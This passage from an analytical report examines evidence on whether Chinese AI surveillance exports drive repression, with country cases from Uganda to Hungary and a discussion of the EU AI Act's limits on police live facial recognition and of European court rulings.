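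The researchers also looked at which features of a democracy seemed to prevent repression. Huawei transfers led to less digital repression where civil society was active, courts worked well and the media were free. Where these checks were weak, democracies were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor social media than to block websites or arrest people. They could not tell which check matters most, because countries with good courts usually have free media too.

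In many years, India has imposed more internet shutdowns than any other country, but whether it counts as a democracy depends on where researchers draw the line. Carter and Carter describe it as a democracy, setting the cutoff at 0.42 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. India scored 0.44 in 2021, but V-Dem itself classified it as an electoral autocracy that year. Carter and Carter's main results held when they moved the cutoff as low as 0.33 and as high as 0.6.

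### Chinese AI and the quality of elections

Beraja and colleagues studied surveillance AI itself, but they looked at elections rather than at how police used the tools. Their index of electoral quality covers whether the opposition can run without harassment, whether the media are biased, whether voting is peaceful and whether monitors attend. Countries without elections get the lowest score. The economists compared the change in each country's score between 2005–2007 and 2018–2020 with the number of AI deals the country made with China in years of high unrest.

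Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, an increase of one standard deviation in these deals was associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 points in electoral quality (standard error about 0.21). Among 45 mature democracies, the estimates ranged from −0.16 to +0.29, depending on the controls. The difference between the two groups is 1.6 to 3.1 times its standard error, so it is probably real.

The AI is unlikely to have caused a decline that large. The average score is 0.3 in mature democracies and −0.4 elsewhere, so the estimated fall is about as large as the gap between the two groups. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged only 2.2 deals with China in 14 years, and a few camera systems alone could hardly do so much damage to a country's elections. A government that was already harassing opponents and taking over television stations might well buy cameras too. The economists themselves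 think this may be the explanation.

The main comparison also ignores the order of events. A country whose elections deteriorated in 2010 and that bought Chinese AI in 2017 would fit the pattern as well as one that bought it first. The economists partly addressed this by calculating separately that electoral quality also fell in the two years after such purchases. But a government with a long-term plan to stay in power would produce that result too.

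They also counted how many autocracies and weak democracies became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI in years of high unrest, one made the transition (5%). Of the 23 that bought less, five did (22%). The difference of 17 percentage points has a standard error of about 10 points. If the six new democracies were distributed at random among the 44 countries, one or none would be in the group that bought more about 11% of the time.

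Even if the gap were too large to be due to chance, it would have an obvious alternative explanation. Some governments respond to protests by negotiating and others by buying surveillance systems, and those that negotiate are more likely to become democracies whether or not the systems work. The figures also don't help much with prediction. Guessing that none of the 44 countries would become a consolidated democracy would be right for 38 of them, and knowing which were heavy buyers would not improve on that, because most of the other countries stayed undemocratic too.

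### Uganda and Ethiopia

Individual cases can show how a government's politics affects what it does with the technology. In 2018, Ugandan security forces were monitoring Bobi Wine, a musician who became the main challenger to President Yoweri Museveni in the 2021 election. Police had installed spyware on his phone and asked Huawei engineers, who worked in the same office, to help operate it. The engineers helped them intercept Wine's encrypted messages, listen through his phone and track his location, according to press investigations that Carter and Carter cite. Huawei denied the allegations.

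The spyware case shows what Ugandan police were willing to do a year before the government signed its $126 million contract with Huawei for facial recognition. It does not show that Uganda misused its cameras, because spyware isn't AI surveillance. Gagliardone reports that Huawei had also invited Ugandan officials to Algiers in 2017 to study the city's video surveillance. One official said they had discussed hacking opponents who could threaten national security.

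Uganda's constitution guarantees a right to privacy, but the government ignored laws that forbade its surveillance and passed new ones that gave it more freedom. A 2010 law let it monitor private communications, and laws in 2011 and 2022 made some online speech a crime, with prison terms of up to ten years.

In Ethiopia, political leadership seems to have affected repression more than Chinese technology did. Almost half of the $6.8 billion that China lent African countries for communications between 2000 and 2016 went to Ethiopia. The Ethiopian government also got surveillance training from the US National Security Agency and used spyware from European companies against journalists and opposition leaders abroad. Gagliardone wrote in December 2020 that press freedom improved dramatically after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister, although the country still used the same Chinese-built network.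 Abiy had previously run the country's cyber intelligence agency, so he knew what the equipment could do. However, an improvement over two years does not show how the government would behave in a crisis.

An elected government can behave much like Museveni's. In Zambia, security forces under President Edward Lungu used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' encrypted messages, track them and arrest them. Carter and Carter treat Zambia as an example of an elected government using the technology to weaken democratic institutions.

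### Costa Rica and Belgrade

Carter and Carter present Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei transfers, as an example of democratic checks working. In 2018, shortly after his election, President Carlos Alvarado Quesada quietly created a unit that collected confidential personal data from other government bodies. He later said it was meant to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado closed the unit.

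Costa Rica's checks worked only after the government had been collecting data for well over a year. Closing the unit did little to protect citizens whose records it had already copied. There is no sign that the unit used Huawei equipment or AI. The case is useful mainly because prosecutors could search the president's offices, which is hard to imagine in Museveni's Uganda.

Belgrade is an intermediate case, since V-Dem classifies Serbia as an electoral autocracy. After officials contracted Huawei to build a camera network there, the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, organised a public campaign against it. Feldstein describes how activists put "under surveillance" stickers on camera poles, with codes linking to the campaign's website. In 2021 the government withdrew a draft police law that would have authorised mass biometric surveillance.

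The campaign did not stop Belgrade from getting cameras, so Serbia would still count as an adopter in the AIGS Index. But the campaign may have affected how openly and how soon police could use facial recognition on the footage. Feldstein argues that campaigners can still watch for abuse after a government has completed a system. This is easier in Serbia than in a closed autocracy, so dividing countries only into democracies and autocracies would miss part of what limits abuse.

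### The European Union's limits on live facial recognition

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal limit on police facial recognition in democracies. Öge and Quintin (2025), in *Global Frameworks for Regulating Facial Recognition Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, contrast the EU with the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law, and with India, where oversight is weak. They report that China strictly regulates private companies' use of the technology but holds the state to little account for its own use. A country can therefore have detailed rules on facial recognition that hardly affect its police.

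The Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three groups of exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police also need a national law that permits such use, and authorisation from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

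The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk and subjects to conditions, including authorisation for searches for particular suspects. These conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. A police force that scanned a crowd live without a valid exception would break the ban, but it could film the crowd and search the footage the next day without breaking it.

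### Hungary under two governments

Hungary has recently had two governments with the same legal powers, which allows a comparison. In March 2025, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, parliament changed the law so that police could ban gatherings that depicted homosexuality or transgender people. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that people who attended a banned march also became liable to fines, and that police could use automated facial recognition for any petty offence. Rights groups said the obvious purpose was to scare people away from Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs.

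Attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes in the AI Act's exceptions, so identifying marchers live would almost certainly have broken the EU ban. The ban would not have covered searches of recorded images. The Budapest march in June 2025 was much larger than usual despite the threat, and police later said they would not fine the participants. A power like this can discourage people from protesting even if police never run a search, so a count of searches would underestimate its effect.

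In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against the part of Hungary's child protection law that the assembly ban relied on. Péter Magyar's government took office in May. Police accepted that year's Budapest Pride, held on 27 June, although the assembly ban and the facial recognition rule were still law. Rights groups asked the new government to repeal the ban, restore the earlier facial recognition law and consult the public on which offences were serious enough to justify the technology.

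The practice had thus changed before the law did. In July the health minister also had facial recognition switched off in the entry systems of state hospitals (Gazda, 2026, *Arcfelismerő szoftver kikapcsolva*). In September Human Rights Watch called the new government's reforms an important but unfinished step (*Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do*, 2026). Parliament voted in October to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the child protection law (Lavers, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*). This should remove the grounds for banning a Pride march, but it would not by itself limit the use of facial recognition for other petty offences, such as those at an unrelated demonstration.

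Hungary therefore supports the view that politics affects use. The police had the same powers in June 2025 and June 2026 but treated the marches differently. But the court's ruling and the change of government came within weeks of each other, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

### What European courts require

Judges in Europe have ruled against police facial recognition, but usually without banning it altogether. Simone Kuhlmann explains why in a chapter of Matulionyte and Zalnieriute's *Facial Recognition Technology across the Globe* (2024). Under European law, governments can limit rights such as privacy and data protection if they have a specific legal basis, a legitimate purpose and adequate safeguards. The British Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the rules left officers too much discretion, and a government can meet that objection by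 writing more precise rules.

Errors alone are also unlikely to make a system unlawful. Kuhlmann cites tests in which leading algorithms identified between 36% and 87% of people walking through a sports venue, depending on camera placement. But the EU's top court has accepted security measures with considerable error rates, such as the automated screening of air passengers, as long as they serve their purpose to some extent and people check the results.

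The courts are stricter about surveillance that covers everyone. Kuhlmann considers live facial recognition in public a particularly serious intrusion because it captures people who have no connection with any crime. In the Croydon trial, police made one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. In cases about telephone and internet records, the EU court rejected general retention but allowed it for places with a lot of serious crime, or busy sites such as airports and stations. If judges applied the same reasoning to facial recognition, police could still use it in many of the places where it would scan the most people.

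Court rulings also have little effect unless governments obey them. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police had traced with facial recognition after he protested peacefully and alone on the metro. The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia the year before, so the ruling was unlikely to change what the police did. British police, by contrast, had to revise their policies after they lost in court.

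### Whether limits stop use or license it

Some limits have clearly stopped particular uses of surveillance technology. French law kept facial recognition switched off on the cameras that Huawei gave Valenciennes. A court halted Buenos Aires's system for recognizing fugitives, and Costa Rica's president closed his data unit. In each case the authorities already had the technology, so a list of adopters would not show the limit's effect.

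Other limits partly authorise use. A government that wants to use the exceptions to the AI Act's ban must pass a law setting out when police may scan crowds, so the ban provides a template for authorising the practice. Sweden has proposed such a law, which would allow live facial recognition against serious crime. In Britain, police greatly expanded live facial recognition after the 2020 judgment, though improved software and political support may explain this better than clearer rules do. In the United States, even the strictest local bans have not always lasted.

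A law can reduce the rate of abuse while increasing use. Suppose police carry out 100 live operations a year without clear rules and misuse the cameras in 10 of them. Parliament then passes a law with good safeguards, and police, now confident that they are acting legally, carry out 1,000 operations and misuse the cameras in 20. The rate of misuse has fallen from 10% to 2%, but the number of abuses has doubled, and police have scanned ten times as many people. Someone who cares most about unlawful targeting might approve of the law, while someone who objects to any scanning of innocent people would not.

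We would need records of use to find out which of these effects is larger. The AI Act requires national authorities to report each year on police use of live identification, and the Commission to publish totals. These reports could show whether use grows after a country passes its own law, but they will leave out searches of recorded footage and every country outside the EU. Uganda and China publish nothing comparable, so researchers comparing abuse across regimes still have to rely mainly on expert ratings, leaks and accounts from people the police have targeted.
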